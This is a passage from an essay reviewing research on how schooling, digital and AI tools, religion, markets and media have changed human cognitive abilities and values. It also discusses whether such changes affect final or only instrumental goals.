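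Nobody was randomly assigned to learn the script, and men who were already good at explaining things may have been keener to write letters. Prior ability is a less plausible explanation for the listening test result, because the advantage was limited to one kind of sentence. The Vai used writing for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected broader effects in societies that use it for many. Their study therefore doesn't show that literacy has narrow effects everywhere.

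### What a year of school adds to test scores

The Vai who had gone to school may also have differed from the rest before they started. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, gathered studies that try to remove such differences. They combined 42 sets of data, covering about 616,000 people, from three research designs:

| Design | Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Average age at final test |
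|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test score | People with similar scores in youth who then got different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |
| Change in the law | People whom a rise in compulsory schooling affected and people it did not | 2.1 | 48 |
| School-entry date | Children of nearly the same age who started school a year apart because of their birthdays | 5.2 | 10 |

A Norwegian study used the second design. In the 1960s, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, starting in some municipalities earlier than others. Researchers compared the IQ scores of young men from different municipalities when they entered military service, and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points.

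The estimate from school-entry dates is so large partly because many of those tests covered material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on these tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed these children into adulthood. The gains from changes in the law do seem to last, since they were no smaller at about age 70 than at 18.

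Even the lowest estimate may be too high. Childhood tests measure ability with some error, so matching people on their scores doesn't fully match them on ability. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a 2024 critique of this design, found a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for the error.

A simple calculation shows how large the problem could be. Let ρ be the correlation between ability and years of education, and r the share of the variation in childhood scores that reflects real ability. Even if education had no effect, a person one standard deviation higher in education would seem to have gained

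ρ(1 − r)/(1 − ρ²r) standard deviations of ability.

If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.8, this comes to 0.125, or about 1.9 IQ points. If one standard deviation of education is 2.5 years, the false gain is 0.75 points per year, more than half of the 1.2 points in the table.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from each year of school add up, so the two points per year estimated from changes in the law may not multiply across twelve years. The laws also mostly affected pupils who would otherwise have left as early as they could, and other pupils might gain more or less.

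A higher score may not mean someone has become better at thinking in general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general ability, or g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at age 70. Education was linked to better performance on particular skills, but not through any rise in g. This fits the Vai results, though the study also relies on an imperfect childhood score.

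Specific skills can still help with unfamiliar problems. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that what people learn in school may raise their memory and reasoning scores by giving them better strategies and more practice at taking tests.

### Brain scans decades after an extra year of school

In 1972, Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for children born on or after 1 September 1957. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, used this change as a natural experiment, comparing brain scans of people born on either side of that date. The scans were taken about 46 years after the change for UK Biobank, a large research project that relies on volunteers. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a method because it gives a striking result.

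If the extra year had a lasting effect on brain structure, the measurements should jump at the cutoff date. Judd and Kievit found no jump in six measures of the whole brain, including its volume and the thickness of its cortex. They also found none in 66 regions of the cortex, 27 bundles of nerve fibres or 18 deeper structures.

People with more education had a larger cortical surface on average, but that doesn't show that education enlarged it. *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, a study across 33 countries, found that education was more closely related to the volume inside the skull than to the size of brain regions important for memory. The skull reaches its full volume in childhood, so people with larger brains must have been somewhat more likely to stay in education.

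The absence of a jump is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of scans. Most pupils already stayed at school until 16, and Judd and Kievit estimate that the law changed the schooling of only about 10 per cent of their sample. If the extra year raised some brain measure by 0.14 standard deviations, the equivalent of two IQ points, the average across everyone would rise by only 0.014 standard deviations. In one of their comparisons, with about 600 people on each side of the date, the random error in the difference is about 0.06, four times as large as that effect. The study therefore counts against a very large lasting change in structure, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

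The extra year could have raised test scores even if it caused no lasting change in these measures. Learning can alter connections between neurons that are far too small for an ordinary scanner to detect. Judd and Kievit also suggest that the cortex may expand while people learn and then return to its former size, leaving only microscopic changes. They also consider that any effect on the brain may have faded over 46 years.

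The studies of readers detected a change in how the visual cortex responds to writing, while Judd and Kievit measured the size and structure of brain tissue. A region can take on a new function without getting thicker, so an unchanged structural scan doesn't show that the developed brain works as it did before.

### The rise and recent fall in test scores

Schooling spread rapidly during the twentieth century, and average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. He compared how different generations did on the same test, and he also gave the same people an old and a new version of a test. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new version, so if people score higher on the old one, average performance must have risen between the two versions.

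Taken literally, a gain of three IQ points a decade means that an average person from a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Most people then managed farms, trades and households well, so the tests must measure something besides the ability to cope with life.

Flynn's explanation was that people had learned to sort the world into abstract categories. If you asked someone in 1900 what a dog and a rabbit have in common, they might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a modern child says that both are mammals. The first answer resembles Rakmat's reason for keeping the log, and Flynn cited Luria's interviews in support. On this account, people became better at the kind of thinking that schools and office work reward.

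Critics call the gains "hollow" if they reflect skill at particular tests and not a rise in g. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) examined this in *To g or Not to g?*, using the scores of 1,187 twins from the Louisville area of Kentucky, who took three versions of a children's test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose, but the amount varied widely between subtests. Scores on picture and puzzle tasks rose more than the tasks' connection to g would predict, and scores on verbal tasks rose less. A rise in g can't explain all of these differences, but they followed no clear pattern, so they don't point to a single new habit of abstraction either.

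The rise in IQ scores has since stopped or reversed in some countries. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* cites reports that scores stagnated in Australia and fell in Norway. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that German students' scores for reasoning with shapes fell by about five IQ points between 2012 and 2022. The test measured the same thing in each group of students, so a change in how it worked is unlikely to explain the fall. Most of the decline had happened by 2018, before the pandemic closed schools.

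In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used Norwegian military records to compare the IQ scores of brothers born in different years. They found both the earlier rise in scores and the later fall within families. Brothers have the same parents, so the cause can't be a change in which families had more children.

Whether people became more intelligent or only learned new habits, they came to solve different problems in their heads within two or three generations. Some of the growth in capability therefore came from changes in how people think, although schools and other institutions may have caused those changes.

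### Memory and the expectation of looking things up

Long before computers, people worried that tools would weaken the mind. As Scribner and Cole recount, Plato had Socrates argue that writing would make people forgetful, because they would rely on marks outside themselves.

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested how expecting a computer to store information affects memory. They had people type trivia into a computer, and told some that it would save the trivia and others that it would erase it. Those who expected it to be saved remembered less. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a fact better than they remembered the fact. A further experiment suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. After such questions, people took longer to name the colour of words like "Google", as if the meaning distracted them.

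This last result has not held up well. A large project to replicate social science experiments failed to reproduce it in 2018, and a 2020 replication was titled *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*. The result about saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well only when they had reason to trust the computer to keep it.

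That condition suggests a sensible strategy, since there is little reason to memorise something you can reliably find again. The condition doesn't show that memory has become worse. The experiments were short and used facts that nobody needed, so they are weak evidence about the effects of using a search engine for years.

Longer studies of older people give little sign of general harm. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age was about 69 at the start. People who used digital technology had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who did not. If 20 per cent of non-users were impaired, about 9.5 per cent of users would be. The rate of cognitive decline was also 26 per cent lower among users.

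These differences remained after the studies accounted for health, income and education. But people whose minds are starting to fail may give up their computers before they get a diagnosis, so it is unclear how much the technology protects anyone. Most people in the studies learned to read, calculate and remember before they had a computer, which may not be true of children today.

### Losing skills to AI, or never learning them

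Search engines retrieve facts, while newer AI systems can also do much of the reasoning. The best evidence that experts lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared 1,443 examinations, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

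A fall of six percentage points matters for patients, but the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether the doctors would recover the skill if they went back to working alone.

Other experiments are about people who never acquire a skill because an assistant does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz, against 67 per cent for those without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than people who let it write the code. However, they chose how to use it, so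 the better learners may simply have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the two groups would compare after months on the job.

Brain recordings add little evidence so far. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays, and found weaker coupling between brain regions in those who used a chatbot. We would expect this if the chatbot did part of the work. Only 18 people took part in the final session, when the chatbot users had to write without it, so the study is poor evidence of lasting change.

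The largest of these experiments suggests that a tool's design affects how much pupils learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users then did 17 per cent worse than the pupils without AI in an exam taken without help. With the hints, practice scores rose by 127 per cent and exam results were about the same as without AI. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and other people who rely on such a tool may also overestimate what they could do without it, though the study covered only a few lessons in one subject at one school.

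## Comparisons of moral psychology between societies

Studies of schooling and digital tools measure people's abilities but not their values. The human precedent also requires that values stayed the same, which researchers can test indirectly by comparing living societies. If people with similar inherited brains hold different values where their markets, families and churches differ, values are less likely to have stayed fixed during ten thousand years in which people replaced all of those institutions.

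Most of this research is about how people treat strangers. Firms, markets and states depend on cooperation between strangers, so values about how to treat them are the ones we would most expect to change as institutions grew.

### The dictator and ultimatum games

People tend to say they are fair when asked, so economists test fairness by having them divide real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Neither learns who the other is. Someone who cared only about their own income would give nothing.

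In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. People often reject low offers, so a large offer may come from caution rather than generosity. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and the second player accepts an offer of x with probability a(x). The first player then earns, on average,

a(x) × (100 − x)

If people accept 20 units 60 per cent of the time and 40 units 95 per cent of the time, an offer of 20 earns 48 on average and an offer of 40 earns 57, so a purely selfish player would offer 40. The dictator game removes this selfish reason to offer more, so it tests generosity better, although players may still want to impress the researcher.

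### Purchased food and generosity in 15 societies

The best-known comparison of how different societies play these games is *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), a study led by Joseph Henrich. People in 15 societies, ranging from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to residents of a small town in Missouri, played for about a day's local wage. The researchers measured how much people depended on markets by estimating what share of their calories they bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering.

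People gave more where they bought more of their food. The Hadza bought almost none and gave about a quarter of the money in the dictator game, while people in the Missouri town gave nearly half. Religion also seemed to matter. The researchers used a statistical model to compare a society that bought no food and followed a local religion with one that bought all its food and followed a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity. The model predicted that people in the second society would give about 23 percentage points more in the dictator game and offer about 20 points more in the ultimatum game.

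The link with markets remained after the researchers adjusted for income, wealth and education, but it was loose. The Au of Papua New Guinea bought only about 1 per cent of their food and still gave around 40 per cent of the money. Causation could also run the other way, because traders may prefer to deal with communities that already treat outsiders fairly. The other player was an unnamed member of the same community, so the games are weaker evidence of how people treat foreigners.

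### The medieval Church and cousin marriage

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and Henrich (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, proposed that the medieval Church changed European psychology by changing the family. In their account, most European peoples once organised their lives around clans or other large groups of relatives, as many farming societies did. From about 500, the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned marriage between more and more kinds of relatives. Early in the second millennium, the ban reached sixth cousins, who share an ancestor seven generations back. Everyone has up to 128 ancestors in that generation, so the rule could exclude almost every possible partner in a small village. The Church also opposed polygamy and legal adoption, and often required newly married couples to set up their own household.

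According to this argument, these rules then broke up the clans. Families could no longer renew alliances through cousin marriage, and some lineages died out because they had no legitimate heirs. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent households.

Finally, people adapted to life without a clan. Clan members do well by obeying elders, conforming and favouring relatives, but people without a clan have to find partners among strangers, which rewards independence and a reputation for fairness. Schulz and colleagues argue that children who grow up under such norms develop motives and feelings that fit them, and pass them on.

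In Scientific American's *Western Individualism Arose from Incest Taboo*, Henrich explains that church leaders came to believe that marriages between relatives angered God and caused plagues. If the theory is right, the church's efforts to prevent incest changed how people regard strangers, even if nobody intended that result.

### How the researchers measured the effect

For each country, Schulz and colleagues counted the centuries its population had spent under the Western or the Eastern Church before 1500, adjusting for later migration. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, serves as a comparison because it never adopted the broad bans on cousin marriage and enforced its other rules less strictly. For 440 regions of Europe, they measured how long there had been a bishop's seat within 100 km.

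The study measured the strength of family ties with a kinship index based on anthropologists' descriptions of 1,291 populations before industrialisation. The index averages five features: a preference for marrying cousins, polygamy, extended families living together, descent through only one parent's side, and clans that live together or marry within the community. The study also includes twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage.

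The 24 psychological outcomes came from surveys, laboratory experiments and records of behaviour. In one experiment, students privately rolled a die and received money according to the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. An honest group should report a three, four or five half the time, so a higher share indicates cheating. Another outcome was the number of unpaid parking tickets United Nations diplomats in New York accumulated while they were immune from fines. According to Scientific American, Swedish and Canadian diplomats had none, while Kuwaiti diplomats had about 249 each.

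The theory predicted the direction of nearly every result across countries. The one clear exception was a survey question about the importance of behaving properly. The researchers then made two narrower comparisons, one between regions within the same European country and one between immigrants' children who grew up in the same country.

| Comparison | Extra time under the Western Church | Difference in psychology, in standard deviations |
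|---|---|---|
| Countries | 500 years | 0.80 to 1.15 on four of the outcomes |
| Regions within European countries | 1,000 years | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Children of immigrants in the same European country | 1,000 years | 0.16 to 0.29 |

The first row looks far larger than the others partly because it compares national averages, which vary much less than individuals do. The other rows measure differences against the variation between individuals, and on that scale the differences are small. Within European countries, an extra thousand years of exposure to the Church went with about 0.12 standard deviations more trust. If we picked one person from each of two regions that far apart in exposure, the person from the region with longer exposure would be more trusting about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the Church made no difference.

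Small differences in attitude can accompany large differences in behaviour. In Italian provinces with the most cousin marriage, fewer than 30 per cent of households used cheques and people kept about 40 per cent of their financial wealth in cash. Where cousin marriage was rare, more than 60 per cent of households used cheques and people kept less than 15 per cent of their wealth in cash. Blood donation, which helps strangers, averaged about 28 bags per thousand people, and a province with twice another's rate of cousin marriage collected about eight fewer.

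Some of the outcomes may have causes other than family structure. In one test, people chose whether a rabbit goes with a dog, because both are animals, or with a carrot, because rabbits eat carrots. Luria's interviews in Central Asia suggest that a year or two of schooling can change how people answer such questions, whatever their family structure.

### Whether neighbouring countries are separate evidence

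Sweden, Norway and Denmark have similar languages, laws and religious histories. If all three have trusting populations and a long history under the Western Church, they are not three independent confirmations that the Church caused the trust. Suppose we have n countries in groups of m, every country in a group has the same Church exposure, and the unexplained part of trust has a correlation of r within groups. The comparison is then worth only about

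n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent countries. With 150 countries in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 27.

Researchers often ignore this problem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited studies comparing economic development or values across countries and found that few controlled for it. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations and found that about half were compatible with no relationship. *Neighbours and relatives* similarly concludes that, in comparisons between cultures, similarity between neighbours can often explain a correlation that researchers had taken for cause and effect.

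In *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts applied the objection to the Church theory. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They used a family tree of the world's languages to estimate how closely countries' cultures were related. When they did not control for this relatedness, each extra century under the Western Church was associated with a kinship index 0.23 standard deviations lower, close to the original result. Controlling for it reduced the difference to 0.06, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.10.

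We can roughly estimate how this affects the whole argument. In the original data, a fall of one standard deviation in the kinship index went with a rise of 0.21 on a scale that averages the psychological outcomes. Five centuries under the Church would therefore raise the scale by 5 × 0.23 × 0.21, or about 0.24, through weaker kinship. Controlling for language in the first step, from Church exposure to kinship, reduces this to about 0.06. The total association between five centuries of exposure and the scale was 0.65, so kinship would explain only about a tenth of it. The true share could be larger, because the kinship index is crude and errors in it make its effect look smaller.

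The language control could also make the Church's influence look smaller than it was. If the Church's rules spread mainly among peoples who spoke related languages, changes that the Church caused may look like effects of shared ancestry.

Schulz and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They checked their results with error margins that allow for similarities between nearby countries, and with controls for continent. This addresses only half the problem, because wider error margins don't correct an estimate that shared history has inflated. Their comparisons within Europe address it better, since regions of the same country share much more of their history. The association within Europe remained when they analyzed only the 191 regions in formerly socialist countries.

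Passmore and Watts also doubt that the Church started the change. Few records survive of how ordinary Europeans married before the bans, but reconstructions from languages and genes suggest that monogamy was common long before Christianity. The measure of countries' exposure to the Church also includes only time under rulers who enforced the marriage rules. Rulers may have been more willing to enforce them where clans were already weak, in which case family structure would explain the Church's success rather than result from it.

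The theory predicts a weaker effect for the Eastern Church than for the Western Church, but in the comparison of immigrants' children, the Eastern Church's estimated effect was larger on three of the four outcomes. Although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the Eastern Church had more influence, they give little support to the idea that bans on cousin marriage made the difference.

### Wealth, governments and inheritance

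People in a rich country with honest courts can trust strangers because they can afford an occasional loss and the courts will punish fraud. Schulz and colleagues accept that wealth and good government could distort their comparison of countries. They can't simply remove the effect of wealth statistically, because individualism and trust might have helped countries become rich.

They again respond by comparing people within one country, who live under the same national government. The association with Church exposure remained after they allowed for each person's income, education and employment, and for older regional differences such as Roman roads, medieval universities and population density in the year 500. The association was in the predicted direction in all 40 versions of this test and statistically significant in 34. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot firmly establish cause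 and effect without a decisive natural experiment.

The immigrants' children are the best evidence that present surroundings don't fully explain people's values. All were born in Europe, but compared with others in the same country, those whose mothers came from places with strong kinship tended to be more conforming and less trusting of strangers. The same pattern appeared among families from countries that the medieval Church hardly reached, though the estimates were less precise. The link between kinship and values may therefore be real even if the Church had little to do with it.

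Parents pass on genes as well as habits, and Schulz and colleagues don't rule out a genetic contribution. But learning is the more likely explanation for most of the differences, because the Church's campaign lasted only about forty generations and the differences follow its history even between regions of one country. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that people with similar inherited brains can differ in how much they trust strangers or value obedience, and that these differences go with their families' institutions. It is much weaker evidence that any particular institution caused them.

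The labels for these differences can also mislead. In a symposium that includes Henrich's *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes criticised Henrich for writing little about slavery and colonialism in his book on the theory. He also pointed out that the book's definitions of fairness and trust come from a Western tradition. Societies that now score highly on fairness to strangers once enslaved millions of them, so a high score doesn't mean that people extend fairness to everyone.

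### Experiments on whether markets erode morals

Markets may also weaken moral restraint. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people in Germany a choice between taking money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy but surplus to a laboratory, which would otherwise have killed them. If a participant refused the money, the researchers paid for the mouse to live out its life.

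In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46 per cent of people deciding alone accepted 10 euros and let a mouse die. When a seller who controlled a mouse's fate bargained with one buyer, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76 per cent were. Falk and Szech suggested that more people accepted the money in markets because traders share the guilt, see others trading and concentrate on the price.

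People in the markets could trade over several rounds, while those who decided alone chose once, which may explain the difference. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the original difference in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), but after further tests they attributed it to repetition rather than the market.

*Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), a much larger project, tested how much such results depend on the design of the experiment. Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random and ran them online with 18,123 people. On average, competition had a small effect, reducing moral behaviour by about 0.09 standard deviations.

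Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the typical random error of a single experiment. With about 400 people per design, that error is roughly 0.1 standard deviations, so the true effect would vary by about 0.16. If the effects follow a bell curve around −0.09, competition would improve behaviour in more than a quarter of the designs, so a single experiment with mice can't settle how competition affects behaviour in general.

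These experiments test a more immediate effect of markets than the comparison of 15 societies does. Both effects could exist, since a person who has just entered a market may give in to a tempting price, while someone who grew up among traders may have learned that cheating strangers is wrong. Benjamin Enke's *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023) looked for evidence of the slower effect in the traditional stories of 943 pre-industrial societies. Stories from societies with money and trade between communities gave more prominence to trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone. The pattern also appeared when Enke used closeness to old trade routes to predict which societies had markets. This is some evidence that markets influenced morals. But stories record what people admired, which may differ from how they behaved.

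In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023), Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco found a similar pattern among people who live side by side. They studied 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some households live mainly from hunting and fishing and others from paid work. Participants played games in which they could break a rule undetected. Those who took part in the market economy behaved more honestly towards anonymous people, and treated strangers and fellow villagers alike. The others were more honest when their choices affected a fellow villager than when they affected a stranger.

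Because the hunters and the people with paid jobs lived in the same villages, differences in climate, local government or village history can't explain the result. Hunters who favour their neighbours may have much the same final goals as wage earners but depend on different people to achieve them. The villagers weren't randomly assigned to their work, so people who already treated strangers fairly may have found paid jobs more appealing or easier to get. Even this comparison therefore can't establish that markets changed anyone's values.

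## Changes over time in what people value

Researchers can avoid part of the problem with the Greenland comparison by following one society while a new television signal or textbook reaches some places before others. If attitudes change in the same order, earlier differences between the groups are less likely to explain the change.

### Television and family size in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although no Brazilian government had adopted a policy to limit population. The share of households with a television rose from 8 per cent in 1970 to 81 per cent in 1991, and most people watched the Globo network's evening soap operas, or novelas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tested whether the novelas contributed to the decline in fertility.

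In 115 Brazilian novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one. The Globo television signal reached different areas in different years, so researchers could compare births before and after it arrived. According to the main result, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. This was about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, it amounts to 0.175 fewer children per woman, or about one fewer child for every six women. The signal could account for about 7 per cent of the total fall in fertility.

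The working-paper version, by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), gives good reasons to doubt that Globo arrived first in places where families were already shrinking. Births began to fall only after the signal arrived, and its future arrival in an area did not predict lower fertility beforehand. Governments also tended to grant broadcasting licences as political favours, which had little to do with family size.

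Globo's signal had no significant effect on women under 25. It lowered births by about 8 per cent among women aged 25 to 34 and 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later. A rival network that relied on Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births, which suggests that the content mattered, not just time spent watching television. Parents noticed the characters. In 33 per cent of areas with the signal, the 20 most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 per cent of areas without it. But Globo's novelas arrived together with its other programmes, and La Ferrara and colleagues call their evidence about content only suggestive.

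### Cable television in India

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster reported faster and broader changes in *The Power of TV* (2009). They used yearly surveys from 2001 to 2003 of 180 Indian villages, 21 of which got cable television for the first time during that period. In the year cable arrived, women became less accepting of husbands who beat their wives, less likely to want their next child to be a boy and less likely to be pregnant. Women also reported having more say in household decisions.

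Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis on the same data and got mostly the same numbers, but they found several weaknesses. The original paper describes one of six questions about beatings as asking whether a man may beat his wife if her family does not give the expected jewellery. Interviewers had asked whether he may beat her if she misused household money. In the state of Tamil Nadu, about 80 per cent of women said yes to the money question, compared with 3 per cent for the jewellery question in a national survey. Without the money question, cable's effect on attitudes to beatings was smaller and only marginally significant. When they counted only women who rejected beatings in every situation, cable had no effect.

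The Indian study also found no effect on women without schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample, but in Brazil television had its largest effect on the least educated. Each result could be right for its country, but together they give no general rule about whom television influences. The Indian study is also small for the effects it reports, so some of its statistically significant results may be due to chance.

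### A new curriculum in China and a scholarship in Kenya

Governments sometimes try to change what people believe. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks that the government had written for this purpose. Each province introduced them with a new entering class, so pupils who had entered a year earlier used the old books throughout. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces. They compared neighbouring year groups within each province and adjusted for nationwide differences between year groups.

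Students who used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets, and fewer of them invested in stocks and bonds. The books had no significant effect on national identity, cooperation with ethnic minorities or political activity. Attitudes to environmental protection moved in the opposite direction from what the government wanted. Students at an elite university had done unusually well in exams on these textbooks, so other pupils may have absorbed less.

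The Kenyan study, *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016), is about how much schooling girls got, not what their schools taught. In 2001 a Dutch charity offered scholarships worth about 38 dollars over two years to the top 15 per cent of sixth-grade girls in 34 primary schools chosen at random from 69. The competition raised test scores and secondary-school enrolment. The researchers interviewed the girls four or five years later, when they were 17 to 21.

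Girls from the scholarship schools were less likely to accept that men have a right to beat their wives and children, and their parents seemed to have less say in whom they married. They knew more about politics and were less satisfied with Kenya's democracy. But they were no more supportive of democracy in principle, no more secular and no more likely to plan to vote. They also seemed to identify more strongly with their ethnic group and to be more willing to accept political violence. The main results also held for girls with little chance of winning, so the prize money alone can't explain them.

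Kenyan schools at the time relied on rote learning and corporal punishment, and the official curriculum promoted national unity over ethnic loyalty. If pupils absorbed what their schools taught, more schooling should have made the girls more obedient and less attached to their ethnic group. The Chinese government had more success in changing pupils' attitudes through textbooks, but it also failed to change their views on the environment as it intended. Adults can influence the next generation's attitudes through schools, but they cannot choose what those attitudes will be.

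### Changed minds and new generations

Each of these studies covers only one country. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed answers that more than 400,000 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. Some of the largest changes were in whether people thought homosexuality, divorce, abortion or euthanasia could be justified, and in how much they valued obedience in children. Acceptance rose steadily in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed stable elsewhere, so countries' values became more different.

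Rising wealth alone can't explain this. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a summary of the study, compares Hong Kong and Canada, where wealth per person grew by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Hard work in children became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. The summary also reports, however, that countries within the same region of the world became more alike.

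The average view in a country can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a country has three generations of equal size, and 20, 40 and 60 per cent of them accept divorce, from oldest to youngest. The average is 40 per cent. If the oldest generation dies and is replaced by a new one in which 80 per cent accept divorce, the average rises to 60 per cent.

Sociologists separate the two processes by fitting survey answers to an equation with the year of the survey and each person's year of birth. The change in the average is then

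change = b × (years between surveys) + c × (shift in average year of birth)

where b is the yearly change among people born at the same time and c is the difference between people born a year apart. If b is 1 percentage point, c is 0.5 points, and the average year of birth moves by 16 years over two decades, then 20 points come from changed minds and 8 from replacement. The division is approximate, because people born at the same time also grow older between surveys, and b includes any effect of age.

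Dawn Baunach used this method in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012) and found that support for same-sex marriage grew mainly because people changed their minds, and secondarily because younger people replaced older ones. That issue may be unusual. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), analysed repeated interviews with the same Americans. For most attitudes, people who changed their answers tended not to keep the new one. Lasting changes were more common on prominent public issues, such as gay rights.

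Even if every adult kept the same final goals until death, a society could lose those goals within a century, because each generation replaces the one before it. Parents and schools teach children, but they can't copy their own goals into them. *History as Evolution* (Nunn, 2022) gives anthropologists' standard definition of culture, which includes values, along with knowledge and technology, among the things people pass on this way.

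Small errors in teaching could also add up. If the correlation between one generation's values and the next's is r, and nothing else keeps values stable, the correlation after n generations is rⁿ. With r at 0.99, the correlation is still 0.92 after eight generations (about two centuries) but only 0.02 after 400 generations (about ten thousand years). Values could last that long only if teaching were almost perfect, or if something else, such as inherited human motives, kept restoring them.

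### Final goals, beliefs and the wish for fewer children

Most of the changes in these studies could be changes in beliefs or instrumental goals. The Chinese results are the clearest example. Students could change their minds about factual questions, such as how common bribery is and whether officials can be trusted, while still wanting an honest government. Markets and elections can also be means to other ends. National identity is closer to something people value for its own sake, and the textbooks had no significant effect on it.

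The wish for fewer children is harder to classify. Suppose a couple want three children to reach adulthood. If 60 per cent of children survive, they need five births on average, because

births needed = children wanted as adults ÷ share who survive

A couple who want three grown children need an average of five births if 60 per cent of children survive to adulthood. If survival rises to 95 per cent, they need only 3.2. They have far fewer children, but they still want three to reach adulthood. Another couple, for whom survival is still 60 per cent, might decide they want only 1.9 grown children on average. They would also have 3.2 births, so a census could not distinguish the two couples.

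Even the second couple may not have changed a final goal. They might have wanted three grown children to support them in old age, and a new pension could make one of those children unnecessary. We have to keep asking why people want something until we reach what they want for its own sake. If the couple once valued a large family in itself and now value free time or independence more, a final goal has changed, or at least its weight relative to their other goals.

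Researchers could test whether a wish is instrumental or final by changing the belief that supports it. Suppose couples want small families and believe that having fewer children will make those children richer. If they learn that it won't, their wish should weaken if it is instrumental, but persist if it is final, even if it requires some sacrifices. Researchers could also study people whose old circumstances return, for example because a pension scheme collapses. If these people go back to wanting large families, the original change was probably instrumental.

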